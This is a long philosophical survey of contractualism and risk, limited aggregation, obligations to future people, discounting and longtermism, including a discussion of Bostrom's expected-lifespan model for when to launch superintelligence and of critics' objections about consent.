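On the ex ante view, we have more reason to save an identified person, whom we know to be in danger, than a statistical one, who will die but whom nobody can name in advance. In a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bob Johnson would lose a leg under one option, while forty million Californians would face a small risk of death under the other. Suppose exactly one Californian would die. Each faces only a 1 in 40 million risk, so each has a much weaker objection than Bob. On the ex ante view, we should therefore save Bob's leg and let someone in California die, which is very hard to accept.

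The view also creates difficulties for public health. Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a pill that removes the risk, or spend the money on an expensive treatment that would almost certainly cure Arthur, who already has the disease. The pill would save about 5,000 people, but on the ex ante view Arthur has by far the strongest claim. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, connects such choices with the tension, made famous by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many of these cases, but might not in all.

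An ex post contractualist can choose the pill by comparing the death of each person it saves with Arthur's, and then saving the greater number because the claims are equally strong. This doesn't work if everyone faces the same danger together. In another of Curran's cases, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. The expected number of deaths is again 5,000, but probably nobody will die. Curran multiplies each ex post objection by the probability of the harm, so a single dying patient has a stronger claim than anyone in the city. Zameska instead describes ex post contractualism as giving each outcome its full weight regardless of its probability. That would protect the city, but it would also give even the most remote risk of death as much weight as a certain death.

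Curran's solution is to justify a whole programme of disaster prevention. If a government guarded against 2,000 separate dangers of this size, it would have about a 63% chance of averting at least one disaster. (She thinks this justification is much less available for attempts to prevent catastrophes in the far future.)

### Fried's dilemma

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that neither kind of justification gives contractualists what they want.

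Suppose a flu vaccine kills one in a million recipients, and we give it to 10 million people. About ten of them will die, and each of those ten would reject the vaccine if they knew beforehand. Someone could object in the same way to almost any road or bridge. The economist and philosopher John Broome called this result "moral gridlock".

Before the outcomes are known, people would accept the vaccine because it improves their prospects. But when policies spread risks and benefits evenly, the one that gives each person the best prospects usually also has the highest expected total benefit. Fried concludes that contractualists reach "an aggregative solution by a different route". The similarity is especially clear in cost-benefit analysis, which already values lives by what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves.

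She thinks many contractualists avoid the dilemma by judging certain harms ex post and uncertain ones ex ante. Frances Kamm, for example, would let a town's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. But Kamm would not let the town agree in advance that a driver must not brake for a pedestrian, even if braking would kill five patients in the ambulance. By the time the driver has to decide whether to brake, taking the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest.

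Fried replies that no harm is completely certain, since even a loaded gun might misfire. The woman who agrees to a policy beforehand is also the same person who later learns that she will lose by it and wants to withdraw. Contractualists need a reason to give her later objection priority over her earlier agreement.

### How contractualists can answer Fried

Ex ante contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis when risks are uneven. Suppose an incinerator would save each of a city's million residents $20 a year, but add a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death for 500 people who live beside it. At $9 million per statistical life, the incinerator passes a cost-benefit test, because it saves $20 million a year against an expected loss of $4.5 million. An ex ante contractualist would reject it because each neighbour would bear a risk worth about $9,000 a year, at the same rate, so that other people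 could save $20 each.

Fried accepts that considering unequal risks can improve on ordinary aggregation, but thinks such cases are rare because we usually don't know how individual risks differ. This seems less true of environmental policy, where analysts often know who lives near a source of pollution.

Contractualists can also require a policy to be justifiable at every stage, as James Lenman suggests. This requirement matters for the lottery version of Programme B, which a simple ex ante view would permit. If the disease strikes at random, each of the million citizens has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved and only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in the experiment, so before the draw the programme is in everyone's interest.

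After the draw, however, each of the ten people whom doctors must force into the laboratory has an overwhelming objection. Programme A has no such stage, because nobody has to do anything further to the victim once the vaccine's side effect appears. This distinction does not depend on any harm being certain. But it does not fully answer Fried, because it does not explain why an objection after the draw counts for more than the earlier advantage to everyone. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be forced into a lethal experiment, which is the constraint we started with.

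Another possible answer concerns what we owe to people who bear the risks. Scanlon asks for adequate precautions, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers whether compensation can help to justify routine risky activities. Fried doubts that such conditions lead to principles much different from aggregation. For instance, it is hard to decide how many guard rails are adequate without asking how much they cost and how many injuries they would prevent.

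Fried seems to be right about evenly spread risks. But contractualists can agree with economists about a speed limit without undermining their own view, since the two were never supposed to disagree about every policy. Fried grants that contractualists might have a different and important reason for reaching the same conclusion.

### Limited aggregation

Pure contractualism can seem too strict even when outcomes are certain, because it requires saving one person from death rather than a million from quadriplegia. Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is the view that losses to different people add up only if they are comparable in size to the losses they compete with. On this view, many cases of quadriplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

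In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that ordinary beliefs about risk commit us to accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Most of us think it better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death. We also accept risks of that size to cure headaches, as when we drive to a shop for aspirin. If it is better for the five million to run the risk than for enough people to have headaches, it must also be better for one person to die than for those people to have headaches.

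Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, turned the problem of risk into a direct argument against limited aggregation. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates it roughly as follows, where N is an enormous number:

1. You may cure one person's headache even if there is a 1 in N chance that this will kill someone else.
2. Suppose that you walk down a corridor with N buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives a different person one of the N tickets in a lottery. At the end, someone draws a ticket and kills its holder.
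3. Pressing any one button is just like curing the single headache, so you may press each of them.
4. If you press them all, you cure N headaches and one person is certain to die.
5. According to limited aggregation, you must not cure any number of headaches at the cost of a life.

A defender of limited aggregation could deny the first step, but then we could hardly ever help anyone with a small problem. Horton concludes that no version of the view is adequate.

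### Wu's reply

Wu thinks the trouble comes from the series of choices rather than from risk. Suppose that saving 20 arms is better than saving a life and saving 20 fingers is better than saving an arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. On three successive days, you have to make these choices about different people:

| Day | What limited aggregation tells you to save | What you lose |
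|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

You save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, and lose twice as many of each. Wu uses this seemingly serious problem for limited aggregation to question the assumption that a series of correct choices must lead to a result we could correctly choose all at once.

He argues that this assumption fails elsewhere. If you could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain by suffering for one more second yourself, you ought to. But if you faced enough of these choices, you would have to spend decades in pain, and morality does not seem to require that. Tenenbaum's example of the dog in the lift suggests something similar about risk.

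This shows that limited aggregation is not unusual in having trouble with long series. But an official has to decide about the whole series. If she set one rule for the corridor, she would know that letting people press every button would kill someone to cure headaches, so under limited aggregation she should forbid it. The same reasoning might seem to imply that she should forbid people to drive to the shop for aspirin.

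Ex ante justification helps a defender of limited aggregation here. Most people who might die on the roads also benefit from being able to drive, so she can tell each of them that the policy improves their prospects. In Horton's corridor, the people who receive the lottery tickets gain nothing. She can therefore treat the two policies differently, but only if she considers who benefits from a risk as well as how large it is.

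### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a risk that everyone would share. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. It might kill everyone, but it might also cure disease and ageing.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine will keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching kills everyone at once, it increases expected lifespan when

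(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would live another 42 years on average, two more than without superintelligence.

The cut-off depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful launch extended remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the cut-off would fall to 33%. If we kept the 1,400 years but discounted future years of life at 3% a year, it would be about 44%.

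Bostrom also models when to launch, because researchers may make the technology safer while people wait. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a delay of 9.4 years maximises expected lifespan, and the risk at that point is still about 19%. In further models, he gives additional years of life diminishing value, adds safety tests and gives priority to people who are badly off. This priority favours an earlier launch, since the old and ill have less to lose and less time to wait.

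He takes a person-affecting stance, meaning here that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this stance is correct, but thought it worth working out what follows from it. He also denies that the analysis by itself implies any particular policy, though he suggests that one possible practical upshot is to move quickly towards the capability and then be prepared to pause before fully deploying it.

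### Is the gamble like killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction in the model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One critic pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The average remaining lifespan is 42 years either way.

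The critic adds that if we care even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse than the mass killing, because the survivors of the killing could have children. Since the killing would be monstrous, he thinks we should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the two were equal on every consequentialist measure. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, and the killing would leave a few people with enormously long lives while the rest died.

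This is a good reply to the critic's last step. An act can be more seriously wrong than another even if its outcome is better. Programme B, for example, is wrong even when it saves more people than a permissible alternative. The gamble also differs from the killing ex post, because if the gamble fails, nobody has gained from anyone else's death. But if the killers chose their victims at random, everyone would have the same prospects ex ante in both cases, so the two would be equivalent on a simple ex ante view.

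But the contrast between killing people and letting progress continue is more useful to a government deciding whether to ban the technology than to a company deciding whether to launch it. If the company's system killed everyone, then by Foot's test the company would have done harm rather than merely allowed it.

### Consent to imposed risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A commenter in the same online discussion objected that patients normally decide whether to have an operation, whereas in the model a social planner decides for everyone. Some people might not want to live for 1,400 years, or care more about whether humanity survives. A surgeon who thought such a patient was mistaken would still need her permission.

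The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He insists on informed consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing you and your family. The driver at least asks you first, while AI companies have hardly asked anyone.

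Häggström recognises that informed consent in the medical sense does not fit such large projects. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop a project that affected billions, and most technological progress would end. Without vetoes, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks we should not call this informed consent, because individuals have no right to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat the risk from AI as a central issue.

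A majority vote to launch superintelligence would be a large improvement on a decision by a few companies, but it would not mean that everyone had consented to the risk. A patient who consents to surgery gives up only her own objection. If 70% of the world's adults voted for the launch, the other 30% would not have given up theirs, and children would not have voted at all. Contractualists would still have to ask whether those people could reasonably reject the risk. A healthy 30-year-old who had voted against the launch could say that she stood to lose decades of life for a benefit she had not asked for.

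## What is owed to future people

People who have not been born cannot consent to a policy or vote against it. Most large policies also affect who will be born, which makes it hard to say that such a policy harms any of those people.

### The non-identity problem

Suppose a government has to decide how fast its country should use up its soil, forests and minerals. Under Conservation, the quality of life stays at 100 on some scale. Under Depletion, it rises to 105 for two centuries and then falls to 40, where life is still well worth living. The example, apart from the numbers, comes from Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*.

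Parfit argues that Depletion is worse for none of the people who live after the fall, although most people would object that it harms them. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would not have been you. A policy that changes work and incomes across a country changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and the differences spread with each generation. Parfit thinks the British miners' strike of 1974 affected the timing of thousands of conceptions, because it made television close down an hour early. After two centuries, we can assume that nobody living under Depletion would have existed under Conservation.

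A person we can call Nora will live under Depletion in 250 years' time. If the government had chosen Conservation, she would never have existed, and someone else would have enjoyed a life at 100. Since Nora's life is worth living, Depletion does not seem to have made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Parfit also describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. His laziness was worse for the people the leak killed, even though they didn't exist yet, because checking one tank would not have changed who was born. So the problem in Nora's case is not just that she doesn't exist yet.

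Most consequentialists can compare 100 with 40 without asking whose lives these are. The problem is harder for someone who believes in constraints, because a policy seems to violate a duty not to harm only if there is someone it harms.

Parfit himself denies that wrongs require victims. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which we can afford. The first treats pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year are born without a certain disability. The second advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that each year 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Only the first programme benefits particular children, yet Parfit is inclined to think the two equally worthwhile. He proposes that, when a choice does not change how many people will live, an outcome is bad if the people in it have worse lives than those who would have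 lived otherwise. This principle counts against Depletion, though Parfit admits he has no adequate reply to someone who rejects it.

It also does not apply when the number of people differs. If we add up well-being, two trillion people at a level of 1 are a better outcome than ten billion at a level of 100. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* warns that some solutions to the non-identity problem lead to it. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, tried another approach, on which existing can benefit someone even though never existing would not have been worse for her. On this view, Depletion benefits Nora, but by less than Conservation would have benefited whoever lived instead.

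### Beneficence beside other duties

Most of the duties Ross lists give Nora little protection. We have made her no promises and owe her no gratitude, and it is unclear whether Depletion harms her, so her protection comes mainly from the duty of beneficence.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that non-consequentialists can also argue for giving weight to the distant future if they accept a strong duty to do good that other duties can sometimes outweigh. They add that this duty may demand too much of private people, but that this is less of a worry for institutions. On this view, an official should choose Conservation unless, for example, it would force the government to break its promises to pensioners.

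One weakness of Ross's account is that he described beneficence as improving other people's condition, and Conservation does not improve Nora's. His followers would have to reinterpret the duty along Parfit's lines, as a duty to ensure that whoever lives later has a good life. They would also have to weigh it against the pensions by intuition, and the pensioners can argue their case while Nora cannot.

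### How much a generation may keep

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) defends a hybrid theory that adds an option to consequentialism but no constraints. Lichtenberg (1983) explains in *The Right, the All Right, and the Good* that Scheffler thinks we are always permitted to do what is best but not always required to.

He calls the option an agent-centred prerogative, and it lets each person give her own interests M times as much weight as anyone else's. She may do what she prefers unless some alternative has a better overall outcome and

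L > M × C

where L is the total net loss to others if she does what she prefers instead of the alternative, and C is what the alternative would cost her.

Scheffler wrote this for individuals, but one can try applying it to a generation. Suppose the present generation has 100 units of some resource, and each unit it uses adds 1 to its own well-being. Later people will have better technology, so they would get more from the same units, but with diminishing returns. Each of the first 10 units left to them adds 10 to their well-being, each of the next 10 adds 6, each of the next 20 adds 4, and each of the last 60 adds 2. A consequentialist who maximises total well-being would have the present generation leave all 100 units to later people.

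If M is 5, the present generation must leave 20 units and may keep 80. It must not leave only 10, because by leaving another 10 it would lose 10 and add 60 to later people's well-being, and 60 is more than 5 × 10. But it need not leave 40 instead of 20, because it would lose another 20 and add only 80, which is less than 5 × 20.

| Weight on one's own interests (M) | Must leave | May keep |
|---|---|---|
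| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 7 | 10 | 90 |
| 11 | 0 | 100 |

The answer depends almost entirely on M, and Scheffler does not give a value for it. He says that the mathematical precision is artificial and that he meant only to indicate the rough shape of a prerogative. It is also doubtful that a government has such a prerogative. Scheffler justifies it by saying that people have projects of their own, which they care about more than an impartial observer would. A government has no projects of this kind, though it could claim the prerogative on its citizens' behalf.

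If how much we leave affects which people will live later, then leaving less causes no loss to any of them, and L is zero. We can avoid this non-identity problem with a small change, by returning to Scheffler's original wording, which compares how good the outcomes are overall rather than what particular people lose.

Shelly Kagan raised the more serious objection that the formula depends on the size of a loss but not on whether the agent causes it. If M is high enough to let me keep $10,000 that would save a stranger's life, it also seems to let me kill my uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replies that killing would also bring a normal person horror, guilt and the risk of prison, so the two choices do not involve the same sacrifice. He recognises that this reply does not cover someone who can kill without qualms, and considers adding a prohibition on harming people to produce a result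 that is less than the best.

The reply about guilt and prison is weak when the victims live far in the future. A generation that saves money by burying waste in leaky drums will never meet the people it poisons, and they cannot punish it. Without the added prohibition, the prerogative treats poisoning their water the same as failing to build them a reservoir, if both would cost the present generation the same to avoid and leave future people equally badly off.

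### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls asked how much justice requires each generation to save for the next. In his theory, people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society or which generation they belong to. As the philosopher Marcos Picchio explains, Rawls held in his later work that the correct savings principle is the one any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow.

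Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* describes two stages. In the first, each generation saves at a rate that suits its circumstances, until the society has enough wealth to sustain just institutions. After that, each generation only has to preserve this base, and further saving is good but not required. Suppose a country needs capital worth $100 billion to maintain fair courts, schools and hospitals. A generation that inherits $60 billion has to add to it, while one that inherits $100 billion must pass on the same amount and may consume the rest of what it produces.

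This gives a government a definite target that is the same whoever the successors turn out to be. But the principle might permit Depletion. If a country can sustain just institutions at a quality of life of 30, the principle would allow its people to let the level fall from 100 to 40. Many of us would think they had treated their descendants badly.

Critics also ask why the first generation should save when nobody saved for it. Picchio thinks a fuller account of how people would choose the principle answers this question. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) revises Rawls's theory to address a related difficulty. Justice as reciprocity seems not to apply between generations that never overlap, because later people can do nothing for us in return.

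The principle is also limited in that it covers how we should treat our successors but does not clearly require us to have any. Schmidt and Barrett ask whom we would have treated unjustly if humanity died out and no later people came to exist.

### Reasons from attachment

Scheffler's later work gives reasons to care about that. In *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), he argues that some of our strongest reasons for wanting humanity to continue, in conditions in which people can flourish, come from what we already value. He names four kinds:

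- Reasons of interest: many of our projects would lose their point if humanity were about to end, such as research on a disease that will take a century to cure.
- Reasons of love: we care about humanity itself and want it to survive.
- Reasons of valuation: to value music or a language is partly to want it to last.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later people depend on us for their existence, while we depend on them to give some of our activities a point.

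Beneficence still has a role in this account. But Greaves, who reviewed the book, reports that Scheffler finds the broadly utilitarian approach inadequate, largely because it suggests that we care about posterity only out of moral duty and sympathy. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), Scheffler presents the reasons from attachment as additional motives that can work alongside moral ones.

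The non-identity problem does not affect these reasons much, because someone can want people to be playing Bach in 2300 without caring who they are. But the reasons depend on attachments that not everyone has. A man who cares about nothing beyond his own lifetime seems to have no such reason to vote for Conservation, and Nora could not say that he owed it to her.

The reasons also don't determine how much to sacrifice. An analyst could follow Posner and Sunstein and ask how much living people would pay for humanity to survive. But this price, like their other prices, would depend on people's incomes and how much they cared about it.

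### Present rights for expected persons

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that we do owe something to Nora and can wrong her now. He compares a policy that protects people living 2,000 years from now from the worst effects of climate change with one that spends the same money on trivial benefits for us. Suppose we choose the trivial benefits, but people a century from now solve the problem, so nobody in the distant future suffers. Floris thinks we have still wronged the distant people, because we ignored their claims when we decided.

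Floris argues that we can wrong people who do not yet exist, because we can respect someone who does not exist at present, as when we carry out a dead woman's wishes because they were hers. He calls people in the distant future "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist, and says that this status gives them rights against us now.

To deal with the non-identity problem, he borrows Rahul Kumar's idea that we can owe something to a person under a general description, such as "whoever lives here in 2,000 years". What we owe does not depend on which individual fits the description.

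But Floris does not think that expected persons are our equals at present. His argument has three steps:

1. Present people have moral status because they are persons, and distant people have it because they are expected to be persons.
2. Being expected to be a person matters only because being a person matters, just as an opportunity to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is.
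3. If one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, it is less valuable than the other. Present people therefore have a higher status now, although distant people will have the same status as us once they exist.

Future people's rights are accordingly less stringent than ours, but a weighty right of theirs can still override a minor right of ours. Floris therefore rejects spending the money on trivial benefits for people alive today. If the money would instead feed people who are going hungry today, and their interests were as weighty as those of future people, he would feed the hungry.

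The third step is open to doubt. A ticket certain to win $100 is valuable only for the sake of the prize, but it is hardly worth less than $100. Perhaps distant people's claims should be weaker only to the extent that their existence is uncertain. In Parfit's example, someone leaves a man-trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old. This example also counts against Floris. Suppose you have set two traps and have time to remove only one. One will maim a child tomorrow, and the other will maim a child who has not yet been conceived. Floris's view seems to require you to save the child who already exists, but many people would think you might as well toss a coin.

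A policy that risked human extinction creates another difficulty, because it would make later people less likely to exist and so might weaken the rights that count against it. Floris could avoid this by measuring how likely those people are to exist before the government makes its choice.

### Broome's division of climate duties

Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, accepts that the non-identity problem limits what we owe to particular future people, and distinguishes two kinds of duty. We owe duties of justice, such as the duty not to harm, to particular people, who have a right that we fulfil them. The duty of goodness is a duty to make the world better, and we owe it to nobody in particular.

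Broome thinks that, for individuals, climate change is a matter of justice. He uses David Frame's rough calculation that an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a lifetime. These emissions will shorten other people's lives by some months in total, or by a day or two for each year of emissions. You could prevent that harm by offsetting, which means paying for an equal reduction elsewhere. At about $10 a tonne, offsetting 20 to 30 tonnes a year costs $200 to $300.

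Spending money to cut your emissions would be a poor use of it if your only aim were to improve the world. For a few hundred dollars, a charity could cure someone of tuberculosis and extend her life by years or decades. Broome concludes that the duty of goodness hardly requires you to cut your emissions, but that justice does, because you are knowingly doing serious harm to other people, mostly for your own benefit, and could easily stop. Giving to the charity does not entitle you to harm someone else. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* accepts that emissions matter morally, but leaves open whether an individual ever ought, all things considered, to reduce or offset them.

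Governments have duties of justice too, but Broome gives two reasons why goodness is relatively more important for them. The first is the non-identity problem. One driver's emissions affect the identity of few people in the next few generations, so the problem gives the driver little excuse. A national climate policy changes nearly everyone's life, so within a few generations it changes who exists. The second is that large governments control far more resources. Even after paying for tuberculosis treatment, malaria control and clean water, they could still improve the world by cutting emissions.

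The division oddly implies that even if 50 million drivers each do an injustice to future people, their nation does almost none. In *Climate Matters for Future People*, Bou-Habib notes a related puzzle. A law that cut everyone's emissions would stop present people from harming future people, but it would not protect any future person from harm, because the law would change who is born.

Bou-Habib mainly objects that the division gives posterity too little weight. Broome thinks a government may build a motorway through a farmer's land because this does so much good. Bou-Habib replies that benefits to particular motorists outweigh the farmer's claim. Cutting emissions mostly causes better-off people to exist in place of worse-off ones, which he thinks is a much weaker consideration. It might not justify taking jobs from poor people in China and India who are alive today.

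He therefore proposes a further duty, to respect the value of human life by not creating conditions in which people can make little of their lives. In his example, Ann is alive now and will live into the next period. We can choose between two futures:

| | Ann's well-being now | Ann's well-being later | The new person's well-being in each of two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 8 | 6 | Ben: 2 |
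| Second future | 8 | 5 | Cara: 3 |

The first future is better for Ann and worse for nobody, since Ben would not exist in the second. Bou-Habib still thinks we should choose the second, because Ben's life would be so restricted. That choice seems right, but the example does not establish a new kind of duty. Total well-being is 19 in the second future and 18 in the first, so one could instead conclude that the duty of goodness is stronger than he allows.

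### What the discount rate does to posterity

Someone who relies on the duty of goodness must weigh present costs against benefits in the distant future, which cost-benefit analysts do with a discount rate. The choice of rate makes a large difference over 30 years and can decide the result over 200. For example, it could determine whether an analysis favors a mine that would earn $10 million now but later do $1 billion of damage to a water supply.

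| Annual discount rate | Present value of the damage if it comes in 100 years | Present value if it comes in 200 years | Does the mine pass if the damage comes in 200 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | $1 billion | No |
| 1% | $370 million | $137 million | No |
| 2% | $138 million | $19 million | No |
| 3% | $52 million | $2.7 million | Yes |
| 7% | $1.2 million | $1,300 | Yes |

The mine fails at the 2% rate the White House adopted in 2023, but passes at both rates in the reinstated 2003 guidance.

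Economists often divide the rate into parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people get richer. The pure time preference, δ, counts well-being for less merely because it comes later. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year and η is 1, growth alone gives a rate of 1.5%. The damage in 200 years then has a present value of about $51 million, so the mine fails. Adding a pure time preference of 1.5% raises the rate to 3%, and the mine passes.

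The growth term is easy to defend if later people will be richer, since $100 would be worth less to them than to us. Under Depletion, however, people eventually become poorer than we are, so an additional dollar would be worth more to them, and this part of the rate should be negative.

Another defence of discounting is that we could invest money now and compensate people later. Broome cites William Nordhaus's calculation that $7.40, invested at 5.5% a year, is enough to compensate for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. If all that harm came 100 years from now, it would amount to about $1,565, and at a 2% return we would have to set aside $216. But the people harmed are not compensated unless someone sets up the fund. Broome points out that even if we did, we could not compensate each victim individually, as justice requires.

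Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject a pure time preference for well-being, or would allow only a small one. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, one death today counts for more than 1,000 deaths in 700 years. An analyst who used that rate would have to recommend a waste dump that prevented one death now and killed 1,000 people in 700 years. On a rights-based account, each of the 1,000 has a right not to be poisoned, and the strength of that right does not depend on when she was born.

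Many consequentialists would reject the dump too, because they count every death equally. But if the dump saved 1,001 people now, a consequentialist who did not discount lives would have to approve it, other things being equal. Someone who thinks the 1,000 have rights could still say that we may not poison them for a net gain of one life.

Floris is less hostile to time preference. He compares his view with the philosopher Joseph Heath's defence of it, on which future well-being has less value now than it will have when it occurs. But Floris thinks future people's rights have less force because those people do not exist yet and may never exist, not because rights lose a fixed percentage of their force each year. An analyst can allow for the uncertainty about whether they will exist without a pure time preference. If the annual risk of human extinction were 0.1%, there would be about a 50%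 chance that anyone was alive in 700 years, so the dump would have about 500 expected victims, still far more than the one person it saves.

An analyst who accepts this can discount money but should report deaths separately for each century, without discounting them.

Broome also suggests how governments could act on climate change without first agreeing on how much to sacrifice for future people. Economists usually look for the policy with the best results overall, which would require some sacrifice from people alive now. Nordhaus recommends much less sacrifice than Nicholas Stern, who gives more weight to future consumption. Broome points out that we could instead cut emissions and compensate ourselves by leaving future people less of other things, such as buildings and roads. We would be no worse off, and they would be better off on balance because the atmosphere would be cleaner. He favours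 aiming for this because governments have repeatedly failed to agree on sacrifices. But he also thinks it perpetuates an injustice, since the people harmed by emissions would be paying the emitters to stop.

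## Whether very large future stakes override constraints

Humanity could survive for millions of years, so most of the people our choices affect may live in the far future. Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving their prospects is a key moral priority of our time. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends an especially strong version and argues that non-consequentialists should accept it too. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

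Anyone who believes in constraints has reason to examine this argument. Moderate deontologists allow breaking a constraint when enough good is at stake, and it is hard to think of a larger stake than humanity's entire future.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill begin with a claim about value. They think that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and benefits the far future much more than the near future. Their main examples are decisions about where to give money and which career to choose.

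One of Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimates puts the expected number of future people at 100 trillion. They also think that $1 billion of careful spending on the safety of artificial intelligence has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would destroy this future. If so, the spending saves at least a billion lives in expectation, or one per dollar. The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the risk of catastrophe is only 1 in 100,000, and the spending removes only 1/100,000 of that risk, each life saved costs $100,000, and mosquito nets are a better use of the money. Greaves and MacAskill find these assumptions unreasonably pessimistic, but they acknowledge that the numbers are contentious.

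Even if an option is best, a constraint might forbid it, or a prerogative might permit us to do something else. To get from what is best to what one ought to do, they offer the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. One ought to choose a near-best option whenever three conditions hold: a very large amount of value is at stake, no serious side constraint applies, and any personal prerogatives are minor by comparison.
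2. All three conditions hold in the most important decisions people face today.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

Together with the claim about value, this implies that one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. ("Ought" here depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how things turn out.)

In defence of the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill point out that the stakes matter on almost any plausible moral theory. Many people object to Kant's view that you must not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may lose the freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or avoid serious danger. Nagel thought that results deserve more weight in public than in private life, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because government decisions usually have higher stakes.

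### What the argument does not license

The argument applies only to actions that violate no serious constraint, so it cannot show that high stakes override one, and an absolutist could accept it. Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture may be wrong whatever the stakes, and that a parent may always be free to save her own child. Even if Programme B also made humanity slightly less likely to die out, the argument would not justify the ministry in carrying it out.

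In a footnote, they consider whether long-term good could justify atrocities. Perhaps the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic, but they deny that this would justify the guillotine. Constraints this serious may be absolute, or nearly so. A similar amount of long-term good can also almost always be achieved another way; France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

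A moderate deontologist has more reason to worry, because her theory allows large enough stakes to override constraints. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. That is enough to justify killing ten people under all three thresholds we applied to Programme B. An official could then excuse almost any crime by claiming that it lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and nobody could disprove the claim.

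The moderate can block this in several ways. She can count only the benefits that the killing adds beyond the best permissible alternative, and often there will be none. She can exclude benefits that are remote or improbable, as Zamir and Medina consider doing with some harms. She can also say that causing someone to exist does not save them. Greaves and MacAskill similarly suggest that expected goodness alone may not justify breaking a serious constraint. The moderate needs some limit of this kind, because if a simple multiplier set the threshold, the size of the future would override every constraint.

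The argument is also less clear about how much we should give up. If a philanthropist has already decided to give away $1 million, she makes no further sacrifice by giving it to one charity rather than another. Greaves and MacAskill admit that it is harder to say how much she, or society, should give in total. They think that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that the requirement covers only decisions that meet the three conditions.

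### Mogensen's objections

A 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper relied on the bolder principle that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so one ought to do whatever is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle and argues that it is false.

If "high stakes" means stakes high enough to outweigh constraints, the principle is trivially true by definition. If it means that a lot of value is at stake, Scanlon's case of Jones and the World Cup broadcast is a counterexample. We can make the total value of the viewers' enjoyment as large as we like by adding viewers, but many people think we ought to rescue Jones however many are watching. Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that we may rescue him.

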